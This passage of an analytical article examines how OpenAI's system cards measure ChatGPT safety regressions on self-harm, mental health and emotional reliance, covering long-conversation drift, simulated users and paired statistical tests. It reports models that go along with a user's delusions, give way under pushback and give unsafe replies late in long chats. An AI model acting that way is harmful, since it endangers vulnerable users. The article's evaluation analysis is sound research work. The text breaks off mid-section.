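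In the same update, GPT-5.2 Instant's failure rate also rose from 10.3% to 19.8% on hateful content and from 16.4% to 23.0% on harassment. OpenAI still described both GPT-5.2 models as generally on par with or better than their predecessors. It published no live results for sensitive conversations in this card, so the card does not resolve the conflict between November's live and offline test results.

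### The voice model GPT-Live-1

Scores on emotional reliance fell again in July 2026, this time in a voice model. GPT-Live-1, which can listen and speak at the same time, replaced the model behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode for paying users. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports two tests, one using recordings from users who had agreed to share them and the other using artificial speech that OpenAI had generated from its safety policies.

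| Test | Area | Old voice model | GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Real recordings | Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Real recordings | Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Artificial speech | Mental health | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Artificial speech | Emotional reliance | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Artificial speech | Self-harm | 0.72 | 0.98 |

On the real recordings, the failure rate for emotional reliance rose by half, from 12% to 18%. OpenAI called this a slight regression and said it was not statistically significant. It did not say how many recordings it used, but if the two sets of results are treated as independent, a six-point rise is not significant only with fewer than about 270 recordings per model. With 200, the 95% confidence interval for the change in failure rate would run from a one-point fall to a 13-point rise. A test would need about 560 recordings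 per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise like this one.

The drop is more concerning because OpenAI built the test around recordings that the old voice model had handled badly, a choice that should have favoured the new one.

On artificial speech, the failure rate for emotional reliance fell from 28% to 9%. OpenAI considers the two tests complementary. The artificial prompts cover clear and rare risks, while the real recordings more often include ambiguous remarks, longer histories and repeated attempts to steer the model. OpenAI says failures on the real recordings can be subtler and less severe, but cautions that good results on artificial prompts may not carry over to real use.

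## Long conversations and the GPT-5.3 Instant tests of March 2026

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. It wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT points a user to a suicide hotline when they first mention intent, but after many messages gives an answer that goes against its safeguards. Microsoft had a related problem in 2023, when its Bing chatbot strayed from the intended tone in longer conversations. The company temporarily capped the length of conversations in response.

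A test of single messages would miss the failure in OpenAI's example, because the first reply is good. OpenAI's challenge set already included long conversations. When the company released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, it also began publishing results from conversations with simulated users. GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on self-harm in both kinds of test, but much better on emotional reliance with simulated users.

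### Why long conversations go wrong

A model's weights stay the same throughout a chat, so a model that degrades during one is not losing what it learned in training, as it would in catastrophic forgetting. Only the input changes. To write each reply, the model reads the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, and produces a likely continuation.

A model's earlier replies in a conversation set a pattern for later ones. If the model has agreed with a user nine times, a tenth agreement fits the conversation better than a sudden objection. A small early lapse, such as playing along with an odd idea, can therefore make a larger one more likely later.

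The user's beliefs also build up. Someone might first say that a neighbour is unfriendly, then that the neighbour watches the house, then that the neighbour sends messages through the lights. Each claim goes only a little beyond the last, and once the model has accepted one, it tends to treat it as fact in later replies. When the user asks for help with a letter confronting the neighbour, the model may improve the wording without questioning the belief.

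Warning signs can also be far apart. A user might mention feeling hopeless, talk about work for an hour and then ask a question that would be harmless from most people. A clinician who remembered the earlier remark would stop and ask about it. To do the same, the model has to connect two messages separated by dozens of unrelated ones.

Training may add to the problem. Anthropic found that good behaviour learned from ordinary chats did not reliably carry over to tasks with software tools. A model whose safety training uses mostly short examples might have similar trouble with long conversations. OpenAI did not say which of these causes mattered most in ChatGPT.

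### Evidence that replies get worse

Longer conversations would contain more failures even if the model never got worse, because every reply is another chance to fail. A model that fails on 1% of replies throughout will fail at least once in about 10% of ten-reply conversations and about 40% of fifty-reply ones. To demonstrate a decline, researchers need evidence that later replies fail more often than earlier ones, or that something the user says along the way makes failure more likely.

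*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) tested nine widely used chatbots in conversations with simulated users who had various vulnerabilities. Risk typically built up over several turns (a turn is one message and its reply) rather than in a single catastrophic reply. How the conversations developed depended on the user's vulnerability and intent, so an average over all users could hide a new version's decline with one group, such as people who are manic.

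Mock and colleagues studied what happens when a user objects by varying a simulated teenager's responses within the same scenario, producing 983 variants of 106 scenarios. When the teenager pushed back on an answer, failures rose by 10 to 12 percentage points on boundaries concerning mental health diagnosis, medication and substance misuse. This happened with more than 80% of the 18 chatbots when they had no system prompt about teenage users. Because the scenario stays the same, this is better evidence of cause than a failure rate that rises with conversation length. A conversation can also go wrong early, since a user can push back in the second message.

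In *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), a simulated patient started with everyday stress and moved step by step towards a boundary that the chatbot should not cross. The researchers excluded any openly high-risk message that would trigger a refusal on its own. They ended each conversation at the first violation and recorded the turn. This can reveal a regression that the failure rate misses. If two versions both fail in half of their 20-turn conversations, but the older one fails around turn 15 and the newer one around turn 4, the newer one is less safe for most users, who stop well before turn 15.

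Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes tests of six major models by the Seattle company Mpathic, whose clinicians led the test design. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide, but struggled when the risk was subtle or developed over a long conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) likewise found that, in conversations designed to provoke failures, a safe first reply does not reliably predict safe behaviour later.

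Much of this evidence comes from simulated users and pressure that researchers designed. It shows that current models can get worse over a conversation, but not how often this happens with real users.

### Fixed conversations with poor earlier replies

OpenAI's standard test gives both versions the same fixed conversations, including older models' poor replies, and grades the one reply each version adds. Suppose an older model encouraged the user's belief about the neighbour for 30 messages, and the user now asks what to do next. A good reply has to stop encouraging the belief, perhaps by admitting that earlier replies were wrong, without humiliating the user. Both versions start from the same 30 messages, so any difference between their replies comes from the versions themselves or from chance.

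This design measures how well a version recovers from another model's mistakes, not how often it would make such mistakes itself. A new model might never have encouraged the belief, so the test would put it in a position it would rarely reach with real users. Another model might recover well from an obvious error but gradually make subtler ones that no older model made. The test also ends after one reply, so it can't detect a model that disagrees with the user once and then agrees when the user insists.

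### Simulated users who react

In the newer design, a simulated user responds to each of the tested version's replies over many turns, and the grader then judges every reply, not just the last. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), this creates more varied conversations and can reveal problems that emerge only over long exchanges.

Simulated users make versions harder to compare because each version soon ends up in a different conversation. If one version asks a gentle question, the simulated user may admit to suicidal thoughts, which makes the next reply much harder to write. A version that changed the subject might never get that admission, so the more caring version can face the harder test. Running each simulated user many times averages out random variation, but it does not remove this effect.

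Simulated distress may also be unrealistic. Language models learn to be clear and cooperative, so a simulated user may explain its feelings in complete sentences and accept help after one suggestion. Real people in distress may send fragments, make jokes, contradict themselves or stop replying for hours. OpenAI describes its simulated users as "realistic, yet adversarial". Adversarial instructions stop the simulated user from giving in too easily, but they can also produce a user who pushes harder than almost any real person would.

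Developers can check for this by comparing simulated users with real ones. In August 2026 Transluce, a research organisation that tests AI models, published an evaluation based on 157 simulated users. It made the simulations more realistic by using anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health. Transluce also had people label samples to check that the simulations and automated graders were reliable. The evaluation's 50,000 conversations averaged about 20 messages each, which is enough for a pattern to form but not for the kind of attachment that develops over months.

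OpenAI did not publish the length or number of its simulated conversations for GPT-5.3 Instant, or say which model played the user. A more persistent simulated user would lower every version's score, so if OpenAI changed the simulated user between releases, it would have to retest the old version to compare the two.

### The results for GPT-5.3 Instant

OpenAI gave the same tests to three successive versions. All scores are not_unsafe, so higher is better.

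| Test | Area | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Self-harm | 0.874 | 0.923 | 0.895 |
| Simulated users | Self-harm | 0.845 | 0.920 | 0.911 |
| Simulated users | Mental health | 0.832 | 1.000 | 0.985 |
| Simulated users | Emotional reliance | 0.945 | 0.952 | 0.992 |

On the standard self-harm test, the failure rate rose from 7.7% for GPT-5.2 Instant to 10.5% for GPT-5.3 Instant, a relative increase of about 36%. In the test with simulated users, it rose from 8.0% to 8.9%. OpenAI acknowledged both regressions. GPT-5.3 Instant still did better than GPT-5.1 Instant on both tests.

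OpenAI said that the drops on graphic violence (7.1 points) and violent wrongdoing (3.9 points) had low statistical significance, but did not say this about the smaller drop on self-harm (2.8 points). This distinction makes sense only if the self-harm test contains many more conversations. OpenAI did not publish how many it contains, but if the two versions' results are independent, the self-harm drop is statistically significant only with at least 800 or so conversations per version.

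The failure rate for emotional reliance fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. This is the clearest improvement in the table, but it comes from a single test. In December 2025, OpenAI reported scores for mental health and emotional reliance on fixed conversations. In March it published only results from simulated conversations for these two areas, so nobody outside the company can check whether GPT-5.3 Instant also got better at recovering from older models' mistakes.

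One reason for the new tests was that earlier ones had become saturated. The simulated mental health test was saturated from the start, because GPT-5.2 Instant scored a perfect 1.000 and its successor could only match that or do worse. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.985, a small drop that OpenAI did not list among the regressions.

The baseline matters here too. OpenAI's December system card gave GPT-5.2 Instant a self-harm score of 0.938, compared with 0.923 in the March table. Measured against the December score, GPT-5.3 Instant's failures would appear to have risen by 69%. OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant in February, which might explain part of the drop in its score. But the older GPT-5.1 Instant's score fell even further between the two cards, from 0.925 to 0.874, so the test or its grading had probably become stricter.

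OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3 Instant did better on average than GPT-5.1 Instant and worse than GPT-5.2 Instant. The comparison with GPT-5.1 Instant depends on which tests are included. On the eight standard categories alone, GPT-5.3 Instant's plain average is 0.905, slightly below GPT-5.1 Instant's 0.909. With the three simulated tests included, GPT-5.3 Instant averages 0.921 and GPT-5.1 Instant averages 0.899, which agrees with OpenAI's description.

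In live tests, OpenAI found no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, and it said it would investigate why the offline and online results differed. The live result is only weakly reassuring, since OpenAI published no counts and a live test can easily miss a one-third rise in such rare failures. Live tests also measure ChatGPT as a whole, so other safeguards may have caught some of the model's failures.

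GPT-5.3 Instant's results on HealthBench, OpenAI's general medical test, give mixed support to the idea that training it to use fewer caveats also removed useful warnings. It scored 4.0 points higher than GPT-5.2 Instant on expressing doubt when the answer was uncertain, so it had not lost useful caution everywhere. But it handled emergencies worse, scoring 10.1 points lower on asking for more information when needed before referring someone for care. HealthBench covers medicine in general, so neither result directly explains the self-harm scores.

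### Failed replies and failed conversations

The two self-harm scores for GPT-5.3 Instant measure different things, so the higher one does not mean that the model is safer in simulated conversations. The standard test grades one reply per conversation, and the score of 0.895 means that 10.5% of conversations ended with a failing reply. The score of 0.911 comes from the test with simulated users and is the share of all the model's messages that comply with policy.

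A share of messages can make failures look rarer than a user would find them. GPT-5.3 Instant's score of 0.985 on mental health means that 1.5% of its replies failed. If a conversation has 20 replies and each fails independently, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.985²⁰ ≈ 0.26,

so about 26% of conversations would contain a failing reply.

Failures are probably not independent, because one poor reply makes another more likely. If they cluster in a few conversations, far fewer users encounter one. The share of conversations with a failure is

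failure rate per reply × replies per conversation / average number of failures in an affected conversation.

For example, if each affected conversation contains five failures, the result for mental health is 0.015 × 20 / 5 = 6%. The table applies the same assumptions to all three of GPT-5.3 Instant's simulated tests.

| Area | Failed replies | Affected conversations, independent failures | Affected conversations, five failures each | Affected conversations, every reply fails |
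|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 1.5% | 26% | 6% | 1.5% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.8% | 15% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Self-harm | 8.9% | 84% | 36% | 8.9% |

The self-harm score is therefore compatible with a failure in roughly one test conversation in eleven or in more than four out of five.

The two ways of counting can even give opposite results for an update. Suppose an old version and a new one each have 100 conversations with 20 replies. The old version fails ten times in each of 10 conversations, which makes 100 failures and a score of 0.95. The new version fails twice in each of 30 conversations, which makes 60 failures and a score of 0.97. The new version scores higher, but three times as many users receive a failing reply. A developer might still prefer it because it recovers quickly, while the old one stays wrong for half the conversation.

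Easy replies also raise a message score. If a simulated user talks about everyday matters for 17 turns and the model then fails on the last three, 85% of its replies pass. Making the harmless opening longer would improve the score without making the model safer. *The Slow Drift of Support* avoids this by counting a whole conversation as a violation if the model fails once, but a test that stops at the first failure can't show whether the model would have corrected itself.

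Clustering also affects whether a change is statistically significant. The simulated self-harm score fell by 0.9 points. If the 20 replies in each conversation were independent, about 370 conversations per version would be enough to make that drop significant. If replies in the same conversation have a similarity of 0.3, the correction for repeated messages raises this to about 2,500. Readers could judge such a drop if the developer published the number of conversations, the share with any failure, and the turn at which the first failure occurred.

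### Safety summaries across conversations

A user may also show warning signs across several conversations. Someone could describe a crisis on Monday, then open a new chat on Thursday with a question that seems ordinary without Monday's context. A model that sees only Thursday's chat can give a harmful answer even if it correctly applies its rules to that chat.

In May 2026, OpenAI described safety summaries, a safeguard for such cases. A separate model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to respond to this context, for example by calming the situation or withholding details. Mental health professionals advised on when the system should create a summary and how long the earlier context should count.

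OpenAI tested the updates on difficult conversations about suicide, self-harm and harm to others. If the reported improvements are relative increases, the last column shows the highest possible share of safe responses before the updates.

| Conversations | Risk | Reported improvement | Highest possible earlier share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | Suicide or self-harm | 50% | 67% |
| One long conversation | Harm to others | 16% | 86% |
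| Several conversations | Suicide or self-harm | 39% | 72% |
| Several conversations | Harm to others | 52% | 66% |

The results for several conversations come from GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. On this reading, the model gave an unsafe response in at least 28% of the difficult cases about suicide and self-harm before the improvement, and the true figure could be much higher.

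The summaries can contain mistakes. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A false summary could make ChatGPT treat a harmless question as a sign of danger, and the user might not know why. OpenAI checked for side effects in everyday chats and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. This suggests the summaries do little harm to ordinary conversations, but it doesn't show how ChatGPT treats the few people whose summaries are wrong.

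### Implicit risk and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI tested a similar safeguard, called "safety context", with GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely available model when it came out in September 2026. This system-level safeguard combines warning signs from different conversations. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes test conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, so the model has to infer the risk from the whole conversation and try to reduce it. OpenAI ran the prompts with and without safety context.

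Astra improved significantly on all of these tests, according to OpenAI. It also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, on the simulated tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. A model could score well on such tests by being overly cautious with everyone, so OpenAI separately measured how often Astra refused legitimate requests. It found Astra less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add excessive caveats.

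These results apply to GPT-6 Astra and not automatically to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers separately.

### Testing the model or the product

Running the same prompts with and without a safeguard lets testers judge separately whether the new model is better and whether its users are safer. The figures below are invented examples of the share of responses that are safe.

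| Version | Model alone | Model with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 60% | 80% |
| New | 75% | 82% |

The new model scores 15 points higher than the old one on its own, but only two points higher in the full product, because the safeguard was already preventing most of the failures that the new model fixes. Comparing the old model alone with the new model and its safeguard would show a 22-point improvement, most of which comes from the safeguard. Readers can see this if the developer publishes scores for both models with and without the safeguard.

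The two kinds of test can appear in the same system card. OpenAI ran Astra's main safety tests without system-level safeguards but ran the tests for users under 18 with teenage protections on. A higher score for teenagers would therefore not prove that the model itself treats them more safely than adults.

A model can also get worse while the product built on it stays safe. GPT-5.3 Instant regressed on sexual content, and OpenAI said it intended ChatGPT's safeguards to limit the effect. Those safeguards may not protect people who use the model through another company's app, so the model's own score is more informative for them.

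Extra safeguards can also fail. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would soon send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. It said its tests showed that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently. But two months later, GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.684 on mental health, compared with 0.883 for GPT-5.1 Instant. Switching a user with delusions from Instant to Thinking could have made the reply worse, even though neither model had changed.

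The best way to find out whether consumer chatbots are safer than the versions offered to programmers is to test them directly. Transluce compared the two, using special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It found that the consumer versions showed banners with crisis resources but were not generally safer otherwise. This weakens the assumption that ordinary users are much better protected than model tests suggest.

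GPT-4o was no longer available in ChatGPT when Transluce evaluated it, so the researchers could test it only through the API, the interface for programmers. They cautioned that it may have behaved differently in ChatGPT, where most people had used it.

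## Paired prompts and the GPT-5.5 Instant comparison of May 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 Instant with GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) compares the two versions on the same prompts and uses a paired test to mark statistically significant changes. On self-harm, OpenAI called the new version "comparable" to the old one. In simulated conversations about emotional reliance, failures rose about sevenfold, but OpenAI reported that the rise was not statistically significant. How reassuring these results are depends on how the paired test works and how many conversations OpenAI used.

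### Why the same prompts help

Some prompts are hard for every model. If two versions answer separate samples of prompts, one may look worse because its sample happens to contain more of the hard ones. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to judging two students by exams from different years. Giving both versions the same prompts removes this kind of luck.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes the gain in precision with a standard formula:

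variance of the difference = variance of old score + variance of new score − 2 × covariance of the two scores.

The covariance is positive when the versions tend to fail on the same prompts, as two versions of one model usually do. It is zero when the versions are tested on separate samples of prompts. Miller calls the reduction in variance "free" because it requires no extra prompts, and recommends that developers publish the paired difference and its standard error next to the scores.

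### Newly failed and newly fixed prompts

A newly failed prompt is one that the old version passed and the new version fails. A newly fixed prompt is the reverse. In this invented example, both versions answer the same 200 prompts.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 178 | 10 (newly failed) |
| Old version fails | 2 (newly fixed) | 10 |

The old version fails 12 prompts (6%) and the new one fails 20 (10%). Both fail 10 of the same prompts, so the difference comes entirely from the 12 prompts that only one version fails.

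The exact McNemar test uses only those 12. If the two versions were equally likely to fail overall, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of 10 or more newly failed prompts out of 12 is then

(66 + 12 + 1) / 2¹² = 79 / 4,096 ≈ 0.019.

In 12 tosses, there are 66 ways to get 10 heads, 12 ways to get 11 and 1 way to get 12. The test doubles the probability of getting 10 or more heads because an equally lopsided result in the other direction would have been just as surprising. This gives a p-value of about 0.04, which is below the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

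An unpaired test on the same totals misses the difference. It divides the four-point gap by its standard error,

0.04 / √(0.08 × 0.92 × 2 / 200) ≈ 1.47,

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.14. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, calls an unpaired test on such data invalid as well as less powerful. To match the precision of the paired comparison here, a developer would need about 500 separate prompts for each version.

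Readers who see only the two totals can't repeat the paired test, because its result also depends on how many prompts both versions failed. If the versions had failed only 2 of the same prompts, with 18 newly failed and 10 newly fixed, the totals would still be 12 and 20, but the p-value would be about 0.18. Nearly equal totals can also accompany a lopsided split among the prompts where the results differ. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) compared kinds of user pushback that can make a model change its answer. For one model, two kinds had overall rates less than a percentage point apart, but for every ten questions on which only the first kind changed the answer, there were three on which only the second did.

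Pairing also gives clinicians a short list of replies to review. In the example, they could read the replies to the 12 prompts on which the two versions received different grades, and check the grader's verdicts without knowing which version wrote which reply. Grading errors alone can produce such differences. If a grader misjudged 5% of replies at random, two versions that always replied well would still receive different grades on about 19 of 200 prompts.

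### Earlier research on negative flips

Machine learning researchers call a newly failed case a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined the term for image classifiers and measured the negative flip rate as a share of all cases. In the example above, the rate would be 10 out of 200, or 5%. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) reports that work from the same period found many negative flips even between two models that differed only in their random starting values. One early remedy was to give extra weight in training to cases the old model got right.

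Researchers applied the idea to language models a few years later. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips when the new model's overall improvement was small, and reduced them by training an add-on for the new model. *FlipGuard* (2024) addressed the same problem in training on human preferences, where there is often no single correct answer to preserve.

Newer models still regress on some cases. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was better overall than version 3.1 at judging whether search results were relevant, but it misjudged 5.7% of the results that the older model had judged correctly.

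Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to predict which questions a model would start to fail after an update, using signals such as the new model's confidence and how much its output differed from the old model's. No signal worked best for every task or every update. In a proof of concept, they also showed that a system could send high-risk questions back to the old model. The models were small and answered questions about facts, mathematics and code, so it is unknown whether the method would work for users in distress.

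### Why one reply per prompt is not enough

A language model can answer the same prompt well once and badly the next time. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 the same 18 flawed items twice. The model rejected 9 the first time and 8 the second, but it gave the same verdict both times on only 11. Anyone who mistook the second run for a new version would have counted 4 newly failed items and 3 newly fixed ones.

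The McNemar test allows for this randomness when it compares totals, because random disagreements fall evenly on both sides. But random disagreements make real changes harder to detect, and they make the list of newly failed prompts unreliable. If the old version fails a prompt 10% of the time and the new one fails it 30% of the time, a single reply from each will get the same grade 66% of the time, so the results for that prompt usually won't show that the risk has tripled.

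Cacioli (2026) measured the problem in *Beyond the Mean* by asking small open models 2,000 exam questions ten times each. The average score rose by 1.6 points between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, but 11.0% of questions improved and 10.3% got worse by more than random variation would explain. A comparison based on one answer per question missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. It also flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of them had not reliably changed. For a second pair of models, chance could explain the number of questions that got worse.

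The remedy is to collect several replies to each prompt, average their grades, and compare the two averages prompt by prompt. Wang calculated how large a gap must be to count as significant between models that solve about half of a test's 164 programming problems.

| | One answer per problem | Average of many answers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate samples of problems | 11 points | 8 points |
| Same problems for both models | 8 points | 2 to 4 points |

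The first few extra replies help most. In Miller's example, where the prompts range evenly from very easy to very hard, two replies per prompt reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of replies can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Ten replies to each of 200 prompts also can't replace a wider range of prompts, because the 2,000 results aren't independent.

A developer might instead lower the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's replies are. Miller advises against this because it changes the behaviour being tested. A model that fails a prompt 40% of the time in normal use could then pass it every time.

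### The results for GPT-5.5 Instant

The table shows not_unsafe scores from the May card. For the challenge set, OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant using an exact paired McNemar test and defined "comparable" as having no statistically significant difference.

| Test | Area | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | OpenAI's description of the last change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
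| Challenge set | Self-harm | 0.936 | 0.884 | 0.878 | Comparable |
| Challenge set | Extremism | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.943 | Comparable |
| Challenge set | Hate | 0.852 | 0.904 | 0.827 | Comparable |
| Challenge set | Sexual content | 0.940 | 0.857 | 0.806 | Significant |
| Challenge set | Gore | 0.766 | 0.867 | 0.703 | Significant |
| Simulated users | Mental health | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | Largely comparable |
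| Simulated users | Emotional reliance | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.963 | Not significant |
| Simulated users | Self-harm | 0.976 | 0.924 | 0.913 | Largely comparable |

The 7.7-point drop in the hate score was not statistically significant, but the smaller 5.1-point drop for sexual content was. This is probably because the hate test had fewer conversations or because each version more often passed conversations in that test that the other failed. OpenAI did not publish the number of conversations or how many newly failed or newly passed.

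OpenAI also did not say whether it had corrected for testing eight categories at once. With eight independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about one in three if nothing has changed. A strict correction would lower the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.006, which reduces false alarms but makes real regressions easier to miss.

### What "not statistically significant" leaves open

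A result is not statistically significant if chance could plausibly produce it when the two versions are equally good. This does not show that they are equally good, because a small test can detect only the largest differences.

For example, all four extremism scores on the card are consistent with a test of 53 conversations, of which GPT-5.3 Instant passed all and GPT-5.5 Instant failed three. With three conversations newly failed and none newly fixed, the McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.25. Even with none newly fixed, significance requires at least six newly failed conversations. On a test this small, the score could have dropped from 1.000 to 0.906 and OpenAI would still have called the versions comparable.

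The failure rate for emotional reliance rose from 0.5% to 3.7% of the model's replies. A rise that large would be statistically significant in a standard test on roughly 200 independent results per version. Replies within one conversation are not independent, but 200 conversations would still provide about 200 independent results even if every reply failed in each affected conversation. OpenAI therefore probably ran fewer than 200 of these conversations per version, unless it used an unusually strict test. With 100 conversations and failures clustered this way, the 95% range for the change would run from a fall of about one percentage point to a rise of about seven, so the data would be compatible with anything from no regression to a serious one.

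Later evidence suggests that the drop was real. In August, OpenAI tested both versions again and scored GPT-5.3 Instant at 0.987 and GPT-5.5 Instant at 0.965, so the newer version's failure rate was again more than twice as high. The two tests may have used some of the same simulated users, in which case the second result is weaker confirmation than a completely new test would provide. An update to GPT-5.5 Instant later in May brought its score back to 0.988.

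OpenAI also reported that live tests before the May release showed no increase in undesirable replies about emotional reliance, self-harm or mental health. As with GPT-5.3 Instant, it published no counts, so this is only weak reassurance.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) proposes that testers state the smallest change they could reliably have detected. Kaplan compared two sets of answers from the same unchanged model, where any difference must be noise. On a set of 180 questions, the two typically differed by about 3 points. A separate test of 35 harmful requests could not reliably detect changes smaller than about 11 to 23 points, so a finding of "no change" on it would be very weak evidence that the model had stayed the same.

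Even a precise finding of no change applies only to the settings tested. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful. The model seemed no more self-interested than one trained on sound advice when reasoning was on, but it gave the desired answer 30 percentage points less often when reasoning was off. A developer that offers both settings needs to compare versions in each.

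### Why pairing weakens in simulated conversations

Because simulated users react to what each version says, the two conversations diverge after the first reply. By the fifth turn, one version may be discussing a breakup while the other is answering a question about sleep, so their fifth replies can't be paired as answers to the same prompt.

A tester can still pair whole conversations by simulated user, because some users are harder to help than others. But the two versions' results will be less correlated than their answers to identical prompts, so the covariance in Miller's formula shrinks. In the 200-prompt example, the correlation is about 0.62, and pairing removes 60% of the variance. At a correlation of 0.2, it would remove only about 20%.

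The test would look more precise than it is if it matched the fifth reply of one conversation with the fifth reply of another and counted each pair as a separate result. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026), a study of program editing, acknowledges a similar problem with its McNemar test, which treats five pairs of runs from each task as independent. It therefore also reports how many whole tasks improved or got worse. Miller found that allowing for related questions can make the standard error more than three times as large.

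Testers can recover some of the lost precision by running each simulated user many times with both versions and comparing the averages. They can also stop a simulated conversation at a chosen point, give both versions the same history and compare their next replies. This restores the exact pairing but has the same limits as any other test on fixed conversations.

### Small losses over several releases

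"Comparable" describes only the change from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant. On the challenge set, the self-harm score fell from 0.936 for GPT-5.2 Instant to 0.884 for GPT-5.3 Instant, a drop OpenAI acknowledged as a regression in March, and then to 0.878 for GPT-5.5 Instant. The second drop looked negligible because the May comparison used the already lowered score as its baseline. Across both releases, the failure rate nearly doubled, from 6.4% to 12.2%. In simulated conversations about self-harm, it rose from 2.4% to 8.7%.

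A test against the previous version is bad at detecting gradual decline because each step is small. If two versions' results differed on a tenth of the prompts, a paired test would need more than 10,000 prompts for a 0.6-point drop to be significant. Under the same assumption, about 150 would be enough for the 5.8-point drop from GPT-5.2 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI printed all three scores in the same table, so readers could see the longer decline, but it tested only the last step for significance.

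### Non-inferiority margins and a fixed reference

An ordinary significance test assumes that nothing has changed, so a developer with a small test is likely to find no regression. A non-inferiority test instead requires the developer to show that the new version is not unacceptably worse. Before seeing any results, the developer chooses a margin, the largest rise in failures it would accept. It then calculates an upper confidence limit for the rise and releases the new version only if that limit is below the margin.

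For example, if the margin is two points and the versions again disagree on a tenth of the prompts, the 0.6-point rise in self-harm failures has an upper limit of about 4.3 points with 200 prompts, so the new version does not qualify. With 2,000 prompts, the limit is about 1.8 points, so it qualifies. The ordinary test would have found no significant difference in either case.

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares two release rules in simulations. In one simulation, the new model got worse in one of 32 areas, by slightly more than the allowed margin. A rule that blocked only statistically significant harm, corrected for 32 comparisons, released the model 99.7% of the time, while a non-inferiority rule released it 2.6% of the time.

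Developers also have to avoid testing many candidates until one passes. In another simulation, all 100 candidates were slightly too harmful. Without a correction for the number of candidates, at least one passed and was released 97.5% of the time, compared with 3.0% with the correction.

The stricter rule can block a new model that is better on average. In experiments on recognising handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues kept the old model every time because they had too little data to approve the new one, even when its average accuracy was higher. Keeping an old chatbot can also do harm. GPT-5.5 Instant made significantly fewer factual errors than its predecessor, particularly on difficult medical, legal and financial questions, and keeping the predecessor would have delayed that improvement for users.

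A margin alone does not prevent gradual decline. If each of five releases may be two points worse than the one before, the last can be ten points worse than the original and still pass every test. The developer can prevent this by also comparing every release with one fixed reference version. It has to keep that version running and retest it whenever the prompts or the grader change. It should choose the reference in advance, because the version with the highest past score probably scored that high partly by luck.

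A new version should be compared with the version it replaces as well as with the fixed reference. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901 on the self-harm test with simulated users, significantly below the 0.967 scored by the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant, which it replaced. Compared only with GPT-5.3 Instant, which scored 0.816 on the same test, it would have counted as a large improvement.

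## Two sets of scores for GPT-5.5 and the changing benchmark

A fixed reference version is useful only if its score means the same thing at every release. In 2026 OpenAI published two sets of scores for GPT-5.5, a reasoning model separate from GPT-5.5 Instant. The first came out with the model in April, and the second in July in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which introduced three new models, Sol, Terra and Luna. Both sets come from conversations with simulated users, but GPT-5.5's failure rate on mental health was 1.9% in the first and 18.0% in the second.

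### How the baseline changes the verdict

The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three new models, with each set of GPT-5.5 scores. The Sol scores are for the July version, not the August update that became ChatGPT's default for paying users.

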